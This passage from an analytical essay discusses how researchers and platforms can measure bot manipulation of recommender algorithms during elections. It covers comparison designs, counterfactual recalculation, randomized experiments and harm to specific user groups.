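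Comparing an item before and after the attack works only if nothing else changed. During an election, a candidate may appear on television, gain new supporters or benefit from a rival's mistake in the same week that bots start posting. The same problem arises when activity stops. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) examines a suggestion that Ukrainian strikes on Yandex, a Russian internet company, had silenced Russian bots. DiResta finds that the evidence doesn't show this, and that researchers' shrinking access to data makes the claim harder to check.

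Comparing the target with a rival, as Global Witness did, avoids some of these problems because both candidates face the same recommender at the same time. But two candidates rarely have equally active supporters or equally appealing videos. A better comparison would use past videos that attracted similar genuine interest when they were new. Outsiders often can't tell which interest was genuine, so they may be unable to find a good match.

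The service could instead delete the fake signals and recalculate the ranking, but this can underestimate the effect of the manipulation. Suppose bots give a new video 1,000 likes. The recommender then shows it to 100,000 people, and 5,000 of them like it. If the service later deletes the bots' likes, the 5,000 genuine ones remain and the video may still rank highly. Without the bots, the recommender might have shown the video to only 2,000 people and collected 100 genuine likes. A proper recalculation has to model how people would have responded at each stage, including people who never saw the video.

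A stronger method is to run an experiment during the attack. The service could pick half of its users at random, ignore signals from suspicious accounts when ranking those users' feeds, and count how often the target appeared in each half. The difference would be a fair estimate of the signals' effect, provided the two halves didn't influence each other much. But genuine likes from the unprotected half could still affect rankings in the protected half, which would make the measured difference too small. The service would also have to spot the suspicious accounts in time, and might reasonably decide to protect everyone instead.

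*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes two experiments that changed people's feeds. Guess and colleagues changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election but found no measurable change in several political attitudes over three months. Gauthier and colleagues later found that X's algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed. Together, the experiments show that greater exposure needn't change opinions, and that the result may depend on the platform and the period. Both compared ways of arranging a feed, so they don't show what one group of manipulated posts would do.

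Clementson adds that ranking affects what people choose to post. If false claims spread well because bots promote them, honest politicians and influencers may start imitating those claims. Someone who never saw the bots' posts could then see the same message from an account they trust. A comparison limited to the attackers' own posts would miss this effect, and an experiment lasting a few weeks might end before it appeared.

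### Harm to a group

None of these cases clearly shows an attacker deliberately making recommendations worse for a chosen group. The campaign in Moldova comes closest, since it used some videos to try to convince people that the EU was attacking the Orthodox religion. But it sought to promote certain messages, perhaps to religious voters in particular, which would be promotion to a group rather than degradation, even if the messages harmed the people who saw them.

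A recommender can harm a group without an attacker, so worse recommendations for one group aren't enough to establish an attack. In November 2026 the European Commission told TikTok to change its feed because of the risk that it would expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". This dispute is about the feed's design and is separate from the election case.

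Deliberate harm to a group would also be hard for its members to recognise. Each user sees only their own feed and may blame bad suggestions on their own past clicks. To detect the harm, the service would have to compare the group's recommendations over time with those of similar users outside it, then look for fake activity that could explain the difference. If it tracked only average user satisfaction, it could miss a serious fall in a small group. If 2% of users became 30% less satisfied and nobody else changed, the average would drop by only about 0.6%.
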